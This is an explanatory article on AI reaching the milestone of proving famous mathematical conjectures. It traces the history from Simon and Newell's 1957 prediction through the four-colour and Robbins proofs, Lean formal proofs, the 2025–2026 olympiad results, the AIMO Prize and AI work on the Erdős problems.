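# AI and the milestone of proving a famous open mathematical conjecture

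## What the milestone is and where it came from

For decades, settling a famous open conjecture was the standard example of what artificial intelligence could not yet do in mathematics. AI reached this milestone in 2026. OpenAI's models disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

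### Conjectures and the Millennium Prize Problems

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone has proposed, and usually believes, but that nobody has proved or disproved. A proof makes it a theorem, while a disproof, which may need only one counterexample, also settles the question. Confirming a billion cases by computer doesn't prove a conjecture about all whole numbers, because the next case may be a counterexample.

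Most open questions matter only to the few dozen people who work near them. There is no official test for which ones are famous, but a famous question is usually old and has defeated many good mathematicians. It also tends to have either a statement that anyone can follow or a large body of other mathematics that depends on it. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, takes some university mathematics to state, but number theorists have published a great many theorems that assume it. Lists have also helped to make problems famous, above all the 23 problems that David Hilbert drew up in 1900, though a problem can become famous without being on one. Wilson (2016) points out in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that the four-colour problem was not on Hilbert's list.

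The modern list is that of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, has offered one million dollars each since 2000:

- **P versus NP** asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Association for Computing Machinery, according to Campus Technology's *Eureka* (2007), links the question to the security of bank cards and passwords.
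- **The Riemann hypothesis** states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers, have real part one half. It amounts to very tight control over how many primes there are up to a given size.
- **The Navier–Stokes problem** asks whether the equations for a viscous fluid in three dimensions always keep a smooth flow smooth, or whether the flow can break down.
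- **The Yang–Mills problem** asks for a rigorous construction of the kind of quantum theory that physicists use for the forces inside the nucleus, and for a proof that its lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap").
- **The Hodge conjecture** concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations, and which of their topological features come from smaller shapes of the same kind.
- **The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture** relates the supply of rational solutions of certain cubic equations, called elliptic curves, to the behaviour of an associated function at a single point.
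- **The Poincaré conjecture** states that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is, topologically, a sphere.

The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture without AI, in papers he posted online in 2002 and 2003. He turned down the million-dollar prize that the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him in 2010. The institute's other six prize problems were still open when the first language models appeared.

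### A prediction and a prize

Alan Turing proved that no machine can give a correct yes or no to every mathematical question, as Beeson recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*. But theory never ruled out a machine that could settle one particular hard question, and in the 1950s some people expected one soon.

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and it was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The two had recently built one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which found proofs of theorems already in the logic books. In the speech, they made four predictions for the next ten years. Three were that a computer would be world chess champion, that a computer would write worthwhile music, and that much of psychology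 would come to depend on computer programs. The other prediction, as quoted in the mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, was that "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, quickly objected in a letter to the journal in March 1958. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) reprints the opening of his letter. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, where they summarized his charges that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

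Bellman was right about the ten years. The closest thing to a success in that period came in 1966, and Beeson's account shows how modest it was. Someone was guiding an interactive program called SAM towards a proof of a known theorem, and noticed that an equation the program had derived along the way answered a related open question.

The prediction has lasted better as a standard than as a forecast because it sets three separate requirements: the theorem must be new, it must be important, and the computer must discover it as well as prove it. People who later disagreed about whether the prediction had come true were often applying different parts of it. Beeson, for example, paraphrases it as a promise to "prove new mathematical theorems", which leaves out importance and is therefore much easier to satisfy.

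In January 1984 the Fredkin Foundation, named after the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, announced $100,000 for the first computer to make a major mathematical discovery. Soon afterwards it asked the American Mathematical Society (AMS) to administer the award, which became known as the Leibniz Prize. AMS's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes* still displays the terms, which required a "substantial" theorem in which the computer played a major role. The paper had to be good enough to compete for one of the society's own research prizes or even a Fields Medal, the best-known honour in mathematics. The proof had to be at least as sophisticated as the proofs of classical results, such as the fundamental theorem of algebra, were when they were new. The program had to contribute something like a new technique, a fruitful definition or a suggestion for an intermediate result, and could not be "mere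 auxiliary".

Nobody won the main Fredkin prize. Two smaller ones, for foundational work and for promising current work, went to researchers including Hao Wang, J. Alan Robinson and Woodrow Bledsoe, and were last awarded in 1991. Support for the prizes then ended, and the AMS has no plans for further awards. The team behind IBM's Deep Blue won the foundation's equivalent prize for chess in 1997.

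### The four-colour theorem

A computer had already helped prove a famous conjecture before the Leibniz Prize existed. The four-colour problem is whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Francis Guthrie raised it in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it in 1890. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the theorem in 1976.

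Their argument is a proof by contradiction. They suppose that some maps need five colours and consider one with as few countries as possible. They then list small patches of countries, called an unavoidable set, such that every map must contain at least one of them. They show that each patch is reducible, meaning that a four-colouring of the rest of the map can always be extended across the patch, sometimes after swapping some colours. The smallest map that needs five colours must contain one of these patches. The rest of that map has fewer countries, so it can be coloured with four colours, and that colouring can be extended across the patch. The whole map therefore needs only four colours, which contradicts the assumption, so no map needs five.

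Showing that a patch is reducible means going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. The Birkhoff diamond, a patch of four pentagons, has a ring of six countries with 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of them extend to the patch immediately, and colour swaps deal with the other fifteen. A person can do that in an afternoon. A ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 colourings, and Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder patches by hand would take about five years of 40-hour weeks.

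According to Wilson, in the final version people built the unavoidable set, using 487 rules and inspecting about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries by hand. The computer tested some 2,000 patches for reducibility, and the team had about 1,200 hours of computer time for this. The preprint listed 1,936 patches, the published paper of 1977 had 1,482, and later pruning left 1,405.

Many mathematicians disliked the result. When Haken presented it at a meeting in Toronto in the summer of 1976, the audience applauded politely, according to one writer who had expected an ovation. Some suspected an error in the printouts. Ian Stewart complained that the proof didn't explain why the theorem should be true. One head of department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that they had settled the problem by improper means, and that no first-rate mathematician would now bother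 to find a decent proof.

That quarrel was about whether a calculation no human could check was a proof at all. There was much less to argue about on whether a machine had discovered anything. The overall plan came from people, chiefly the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch, who had worked on the problem since the 1930s, and Appel and Haken carried out the final construction by hand. In Beeson's view, the theorem did not fulfil Simon's prediction, because the computer merely checked cases to which mathematicians had reduced the problem. This slightly understates the computer's role. While Appel and Haken were still developing the method, they worked back and forth for months with a program that searched for unavoidable sets, and they later recalled that it combined the tricks they had given it into strategies cleverer than the ones they would have tried.

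### The Robbins conjecture

Twenty years later the positions were reversed. The Robbins conjecture belongs to Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all of Boolean algebra follows from three laws. Two of them say that the order and the grouping of a sum make no difference, and the third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

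Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation would do in place of the third law:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

If + means "or" and n means "not", this equation is easy to accept, because the left side amounts to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is just x. But a proof can't assume those meanings. It has to derive Huntington's equation using only what the given equations state about + and n. Robbins and Huntington could not find such a proof, and neither could Alfred Tarski, one of the great logicians of the twentieth century, or his students.

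*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) shows how much work people had done beforehand. In 1979, Steve Winker, at Larry Wos's suggestion, began looking for extra assumptions that would make the conjecture true. He proved by hand, with insight from computer searches, that it would be enough to find two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C), which gave the machine a much easier goal.

William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory then gave his program EQP the three Robbins laws and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x), which is the denial of Winker's condition. EQP combined equations to derive new ones until it reached a contradiction on 10 October 1996, after about eight days and using about 30 megabytes of memory. The proof was fifteen lines long. Beeson reports that the job ran in the background and nobody noticed until the next day that it had finished.

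Such a search is difficult because two expressions can match in so many ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which a sum of three equal terms can be matched with a sum of four different terms in 1,044,569 ways. One of EQP's rules of thumb kept 139 of these and discarded the rest, which risked losing a proof. McCune's job was to choose such settings. The solution was automatic in the sense that he did not know it beforehand, but in a passage quoted in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997), he insists that it was more than "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He made many runs, looked at the output, adjusted the search and ran it again.

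Unlike the four-colour proof, this one was short enough for people to check, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Beeson dates the fulfilment of Simon's prediction to that day. Hurd calls it the first time a computer had found a checkable proof of something that real mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. But Simon's prediction included the word "important", and by that standard the case is weak. *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post from the day of the newspaper story, granted that the problem was no toy but placed it "on the fringe between mathematics proper and mathematical logic". *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, from EQP's home institution, Argonne National Laboratory, mentions a few theoretical applications and no practical ones. The method also didn't carry over to the problems that mathematicians cared most about, because EQP could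 handle only equations and most of mathematics needs a richer language.

A machine had yet to find the proof of a famous conjecture. The four-colour theorem was famous, but the machine had not found the argument, and few people had heard of the Robbins conjecture, where it had. Beeson was enthusiastic about EQP but did not expect a machine to achieve both soon. Writing in the early 2000s, he estimated that computers had been first to prove fewer than a hundred theorems, and judged that a five-hundred-page machine proof of a famous open question was "not imminent".

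### Language models, formal proofs and Lean

The systems that did it in 2026 are language models, which are AI systems trained first to predict text and then to reason and carry out tasks. They read and write ordinary mathematics and can use techniques from any field their training text covered, whereas EQP had three equations and a few ways of combining them. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools, such as running programs or searching the literature, and sometimes directs copies of itself. The weakness of language models is that they can write a false proof as fluently as a true one.

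This matters because most proofs are informal, meaning they are written in prose for human readers, who must fill in the routine steps. Checking one is slow and can go wrong. For example, Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years. A formal proof spells out every inference in a computer language, so that software called a proof assistant can check each step back to the axioms. In *The Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier (2008) used the proof assistant Coq to redo the whole four-colour proof, including the calculations. By Gonthier's count, a human reviewer then needed to check only the statement of the theorem, because the other 99.8% of the text was self-checking.

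Most formal proofs by AI use a different proof assistant, Lean. Here is a complete theorem in it:

```
theorem sum_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The word `theorem` marks the start of a theorem, and `sum_swap` is a name the author can choose freely. The brackets introduce two arbitrary natural numbers, a and b. The statement that a + b equals b + a comes between the colon and `:=`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which here takes the fact that addition is commutative from Lean's library and applies it to a and b. The proof could also have been `by omega`, which calls a built-in procedure that automatically looks for a proof of simple arithmetic facts.

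Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. It checks the proof by checking that the object has the right type. If somebody changed the statement to a + b = a and left the proof alone, Lean would report an error, because the cited fact proves something else. An agent can therefore write a proof, read the error message, fix the faulty line and try again thousands of times without a human referee, which it could not do with a proof written in prose.

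Most people who write proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems from across mathematics that a large community of volunteers maintains. A new proof in number theory can use its definitions of the real numbers, limits and the zeta function, and cite theorems already proved about them. AI systems also translate existing informal proofs and statements into Lean, a task researchers call autoformalisation.

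The part of Lean that one has to trust, the kernel, is a small program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof. Procedures such as `omega` may be complicated and may contain bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce. Designers keep kernels short so that people can inspect them. The teaching text *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* reports that the kernel of another proof assistant, HOL Light, has fewer than 500 lines. McCune followed the same principle in 1996, when he used EQP's result to guide an older program, Otter, to a fully detailed proof and passed that proof to a very simple checker. Anyone who doubts the kernel can run a proof through a second one written by a different programmer, as Rubinstein did in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

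One of the two remaining loopholes is that Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof and fill the gap later. A file with such a gap still compiles, with a warning, so a checker also has Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. A finished proof normally depends on at most three standard axioms, and a `sorry` anywhere in the proof or in the results it relies on adds another to the list.

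The other loophole is that the formal statement may not express the conjecture, which no kernel can check. In Lean, the natural number 2 minus the natural number 3 is 0, because subtracting natural numbers has to return a natural number, and none are below zero. Someone who forgets this can correctly prove a theorem about differences that isn't the one they meant. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it and decide whether they express the conjecture.

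## Olympiad gold in 2025 and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), ten months before AI settled the first of the famous conjectures. The IMO began in 1959 and is an annual contest for pre-university students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work on six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Most of the points are for the proof, even when the question asks for a number.

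### The 2025 results

Google DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024 with two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. They scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 system was a version of Google's general language model, Gemini, in a mode called Deep Think. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problem statements and wrote informal proofs within the contest's time limit. It explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them. Google had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints for approaching IMO questions.

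OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, it worked in the same two sessions as the students, without the internet or other tools. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team had started the project only a few months earlier. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* highlights OpenAI's statement that this was a general-purpose model, not one built for the olympiad. The model thought for a long time and followed many lines of reasoning at once. In a news report carried by GDN Online, Noam Brown of OpenAI declined to say how much computing power this took, except that it was "very expensive".

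Both models solved the first five problems but missed the sixth, scoring 35, exactly the gold threshold. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports that 67 of 630 students reached gold.

IMO coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, confirmed that Google's five solutions were complete and correct, though they did not examine the system that wrote them. OpenAI instead had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs, and announced the result right after the closing ceremony. In comments collected by the programmer Simon Willison, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the IMO board had asked all the companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Brown said that OpenAI had spoken to a board member before announcing its result.

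Even the official grading was partly improvised. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Coordinators mark students' scripts more slowly, using confidential marking schemes and conferring with each other to keep the standard consistent. However, both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician could check them.

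### The problem both models missed

Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid of unit squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles must follow the grid lines and cannot overlap.

The obvious attempt leaves a diagonal uncovered. The tiles above the diagonal then have to fill a staircase with 2024 steps, which takes 2024 tiles, and the staircase below takes another 2024, for a total of 4048. A 4 by 4 grid shows that one can do better. The diagonal needs six tiles there, but this arrangement, with a letter for each tile and dots for the uncovered squares, needs only five:

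```
A . B B
A E E .
. E E C
D D . C
```

The same pattern works on the large grid because 2025 is 45 × 45. The uncovered squares form a tilted lattice, with 1936 tiles of size 45 × 45 between them and 176 smaller tiles around the edges. The total is 2112 tiles, which is the answer.

The harder part is to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. We call the uncovered squares holes. Reading from left to right, we take a longest sequence of holes that goes steadily down, with a holes, and a longest one that goes steadily up, with b holes. Together they form a rough X that divides the grid into top, bottom, left and right regions.

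Now mark a square next to each hole: the square above it if the hole is in the top region, the square to its left if it is in the left region, and so on. A hole on one arm of the X borders two regions and gets two marks, and a hole at the crossing gets four. That makes 2025 + a + b + 1 marks, of which at most four fall outside the grid. No tile can contain two marks, because a rectangle covering both would also cover a hole. There must therefore be at least 2025 + a + b − 3 tiles. (If the two sequences cross without sharing a hole, there is one mark fewer, but the tile at the crossing contains no mark and makes up the difference.)

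It remains to show that a + b is at least 90. Each hole gets a label of two numbers, the length of the longest downward sequence that ends there and the length of the longest upward one. Of any two holes, the one further to the right extends either a downward or an upward sequence from the other, so no two holes have the same label. Only a × b labels are possible, so a × b is at least 2025. This bound is a theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935, and well-prepared contestants know it. Two whole numbers with a product of at least 2025 have a sum of at least 90, and 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112.

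### How a competition problem differs from a conjecture

The whole solution fits on a page and uses only counting, but finding it under exam conditions is very hard. Olympiad setters choose problems they can already solve, so contestants know that a proof exists, that it is fairly short and that it needs no university mathematics. This helps them decide when to abandon an approach. The number in Problem 6 is also a clue, because a contestant who notices that 2025 is 45 squared can guess that 45 matters.

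Someone working on an open conjecture has none of this help. The statement may be false, as the Erdős unit distance conjecture turned out to be. The proof may run to hundreds of pages or depend on a theory that nobody has developed, and mathematicians can't tell from years of failure which of these is the case. There is also no marking scheme, so experts must follow an unfamiliar argument to check a claimed proof, or software must check a formal version of it.

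A gold medal was therefore weak evidence of whether a model could find new mathematics. But research is less constrained in other ways. A mathematician can read the literature, run programs, take as long as necessary and make many failed attempts before one works. An olympiad contestant has to produce several correct proofs in nine hours.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) in November 2023 with a $10 million fund. *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches* describes a $5 million grand prize for the first "publicly-shared" AI model to enter an approved competition and perform at the standard of an IMO gold medal, and up to another $5 million in progress prizes. The advisory committee includes Fields medalists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao.

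The progress prizes are contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Each has 50 problems whose answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them. In 2024 Team Numina won the first with 29 correct answers, against 1,160 other teams, and took home $131,072, as ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports. A team from NVIDIA, the chip company, won the second in 2025 with 34. Its prize was $262,144, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*

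The rules of the first contest reserved most of the prize pool for a team that scored at least 47, and rolled that money over if nobody did. The AIMO Prize also required winners to publish their code, method, data and model parameters. By the third contest, the reward for 47 had grown to about $1.5 million. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that the top leaderboard score in April 2026 was 46. Kosuke Nakago of Sakana AI, who took part, said in a talk that July that nobody had reached 47 (*Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (NII, 2026), which puts the year's awards at over $2.5 million.

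Entrants to the third contest had one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and five hours for all 50 problems. After startup time and a safety margin, Nitarach's entry had an average of 342 seconds per problem. Its main model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The model made eight attempts at each problem in parallel, writing and running short programs. The system stopped early if four attempts agreed, and otherwise chose the answer by a weighted vote.

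Over 21 runs, this scored 39.3 on average and 42 at best. Nitarach tried telling the eight copies to use different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, so they would make different mistakes, but this didn't help. The model mattered much more. A smaller one from the same family averaged 31 with the same number of attempts.

Much of the shortfall came from failing to choose the correct answer from several attempts. With 20 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b produced at least one correct answer on about 45 or 46 of the 50 problems, and with 100 attempts it did so on 49. But the program had no answer key, and a common wrong answer could get more votes than a rare right one. Nakago calls such problems "easy to guess, hard to verify". Because the prizes went to the highest scores, entrants who took risks with their time beat those with steadier methods and better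 averages.

### The 2026 olympiad

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported that their AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, with the first perfect score by an AI model. The organisers released the problems to companies only after the students had finished, and set a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and that the rules forbade human help. Seven of the 666 students also scored 42. Outside the official contest, the investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 for all four.

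Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. In October, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 also got full marks on the 2026 problems when it followed a published set of instructions to solve, review and verify in repeated sessions.

NVIDIA entered the contest officially with an open system. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official IMO graders gave the system 30 points, one more than the gold threshold. The system used three versions of the company's Nemotron model and worked entirely in prose. It began each problem with 384 attempted proofs. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. Otherwise it sent the most promising attempts back with criticisms for another round.

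This earned full marks on four problems and one point each on the other two, Problems 3 and 6. The models had scored the proofs of those two too highly, and a separate panel of models later did the same, which suggests that language models miss some of the same errors when they check informal proofs. NVIDIA released the new models, the training data and the code.

### Why the grand prize appears to be unclaimed

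The $5 million grand prize still appears to be unclaimed in December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. No award is known, and NII's programme for its July event with the organisers listed winners of smaller AIMO prizes but none of the grand prize. A month earlier, AIMO Prize (2026) announced another competition, with six IMO-style problems and experts to grade the proofs.

At first the openness condition was enough to explain this. The gold-medal models of 2025 were closed, meaning their developers kept the parameters private, and the models behind the famous results of 2026 are closed too. Publishing such a model for $5 million would make little commercial sense, since it had cost far more than that to develop and competitors could then use it.

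Open models have since reached gold as well, and according to their developers they did so even before NVIDIA's official result in July 2026. Openness in this sense is therefore no longer the obstacle. But a model also has to enter an approved competition, and those have had tight limits. NVIDIA's olympiad run used about 4,800 processor-hours on six problems, while the third progress contest allowed five processor-hours for 50 problems. NVIDIA's run therefore used about 8,000 times as much per problem, on newer chips. The competition announced in June also had a stricter standard of openness, allowing only models built on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish training data and code as well as parameters. That excludes both Kimi K3 and Nemotron.

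The developer of a closed model working on a conjecture can spend as much as it likes, discard every failed attempt and publish the one that succeeds. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize is for a system that other people can obtain and run, and that solves nearly every problem under contest rules, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not meet its terms.

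## Wrong claims and new proofs on the Erdős problems

In the ten months between the olympiad medals and the first proof of a famous conjecture, companies and hobbyists tested language models on the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who lived out of a suitcase, stayed with friends around the world and published more than 1,500 papers. He also posed thousands of problems, mostly in number theory and in combinatorics, which deals with counting and with finite structures such as networks. He often offered prizes for solutions, ranging from $10 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or hard. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), a foundation in Iowa has promised to keep paying the prizes.

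The problems were scattered across papers and letters, and mathematicians sometimes worked on one that somebody had already solved. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, put a couple of hundred of them on a website. Each problem has a page with a status and a discussion thread. By 31 October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open".

On this site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. For a famous problem this makes little difference, because everyone in the field would have heard about a solution. But the solution to an obscure problem may be in an old paper on another subject, where nobody has thought to look. Bloom changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were already years old.

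### The October 2025 claim

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to check the literature. When he asked about one of the open problems, it pointed him to a paper with the solution. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. Scientific American reports that together they found lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

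Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes him as saying that they had all been open for decades. Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, had written that GPT-5 "found a solution", and 100,000 people saw his post, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus.

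Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he personally hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote, "This is embarrassing." Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that the original post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. A month later, in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke correctly described the ten results as previously published solutions.

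The search was useful, and Bloom said so at the time. The mistake was to treat a label on a website as evidence that no solution existed. Such evidence is hard to get, because a search can always miss a paper. People who were trying to be careful soon ran into the same difficulty.

### The first new proofs

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, began giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They noticed that the model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made problems sound easier than they were. Price also gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until a solution seemed to work.

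On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and described the problem as probably the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

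GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof of Problem 397 in January, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that the problem turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the IMO, which a search of research journals could easily miss.

### Problem 728

The first problem to survive such a search was Problem 728, which Barreto and Price solved with AI in the first week of January 2026. The problem, from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! (n factorial) is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

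For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap is 2. Then 7! × 5! is 604,800, and 10! × 2! is 7,257,600, which is exactly 12 times as much. If a = 6, b = 4 and n = 8, the gap is again 2, but dividing 8! × 2! by 6! × 4! leaves a remainder.

Solutions with a equal to n are trivial, because the two products are then identical for every b and the gap can be as large as one likes. The interesting question is about a and b well below n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) states the theorem that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many solutions whose gap is between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Both a and b can be kept between εn and (1 − ε)n, for any positive ε below one half.

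The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things from x. After cancelling, the question is whether C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). In the example that worked, m is 5 and k is 2, and C(7, 2) = 21 does divide C(10, 5) = 252. In the one that failed, m is 4 and k is 2, and C(6, 2) = 15 doesn't divide C(8, 4) = 70.

One number divides another if every prime p occurs in the second at least as often as in the first, so the argument can deal with each prime separately. It uses two facts:

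- The number of times p occurs in C(2m, m) is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. This is Kummer's theorem.
- The number of times p occurs in C(m + k, k) is at most the number of times it occurs in some single one of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k.

It is therefore enough to find an m that produces many carries when doubled in every prime base, and for which none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. The small examples differ because of the prime 3. In base 3, the number 4 is written 11, and doubling it gives 22 with no carries, so 3 doesn't divide 70. Since 3 does divide 15, 15 can't divide 70. The number 5 is written 12, and doubling it gives 101 with two carries, so 252 is divisible by 3 twice, which is more than enough.

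A prime p larger than 2k is never an obstacle. If p^J divides one of the k numbers after m, then the last J digits of m in base p are all more than half of p, so doubling m produces a carry at each of them.

For the smaller primes, the proof relies on counting. In any prime base, between a third and a half of a typical number's digits are large enough to force a carry when the number is doubled. Suppose m has a thousand decimal digits and k is log m, or about 2,300. In binary, m has about 3,300 digits, and roughly 1,650 of them are ones, so doubling it produces about 1,650 carries. The highest power of 2 that divides any of the next 2,300 numbers is usually only about 2¹¹ or 2¹². An m can still fail for a particular prime, because it has too few large digits or because a number just after it is divisible by a very high power of that prime, but this is rare. There are also few primes up to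 2k, so once M is large enough, the total number of failures for all of them is smaller than the number of candidates between M and 2M. Some m in that range therefore works for every prime, though the proof doesn't identify it.

### Who solved Problem 728, and how people checked it

Barreto announced a proof on 4 January. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, had turned it into a formal proof in Lean. Lean accepted the proof, but the website's wording was vague, and nobody was sure which version of the problem Erdős had meant. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a formal statement of the question, notes that the site was displaying a trivial version. Forum users later agreed on the intended question and decided that Barreto had only a partial result.

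The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the intended version. The model wrote an extended argument, and Aristotle produced the formal proof on 6 January. Boris Alexeev, another forum member, ran Aristotle again to simplify it. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean code into readable mathematics, which he checked by hand.

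A forum member called KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems people thought AI had solved, looked for one to this problem and found none. Some people thought Barreto had passed a human's observation on to the model, but he said he hadn't. Terence Tao called the result a milestone and said the problem had been solved "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on the first attempt. He added that similar results with similar proofs already existed, and that most earlier AI solutions were later found to be in the literature already.

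The closest of those results was by Carl Pomerance, who had used Kummer's theorem in 2015 to study divisors of C(2m, m). When forum members asked him about the new proof, he replied on 11 January that he could probably get something similar by modifying his old argument. He soon wrote this up, with slightly stronger bounds than the AI proof's. Meanwhile, AI systems had solved Problems 729 and 401, on 10 and 11 January. People then noticed that small changes to the argument for 728 would solve both. The three solutions are stronger evidence that models could quickly adapt a known method than that they could invent one.

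### Gemini and 700 open problems

Individual successes don't show how often a model fails. Google DeepMind gave a better idea of this in January 2026 by running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, used AI to filter the answers before human experts graded what was left:

| Stage | Number |
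|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI filter as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that experts could grade | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |

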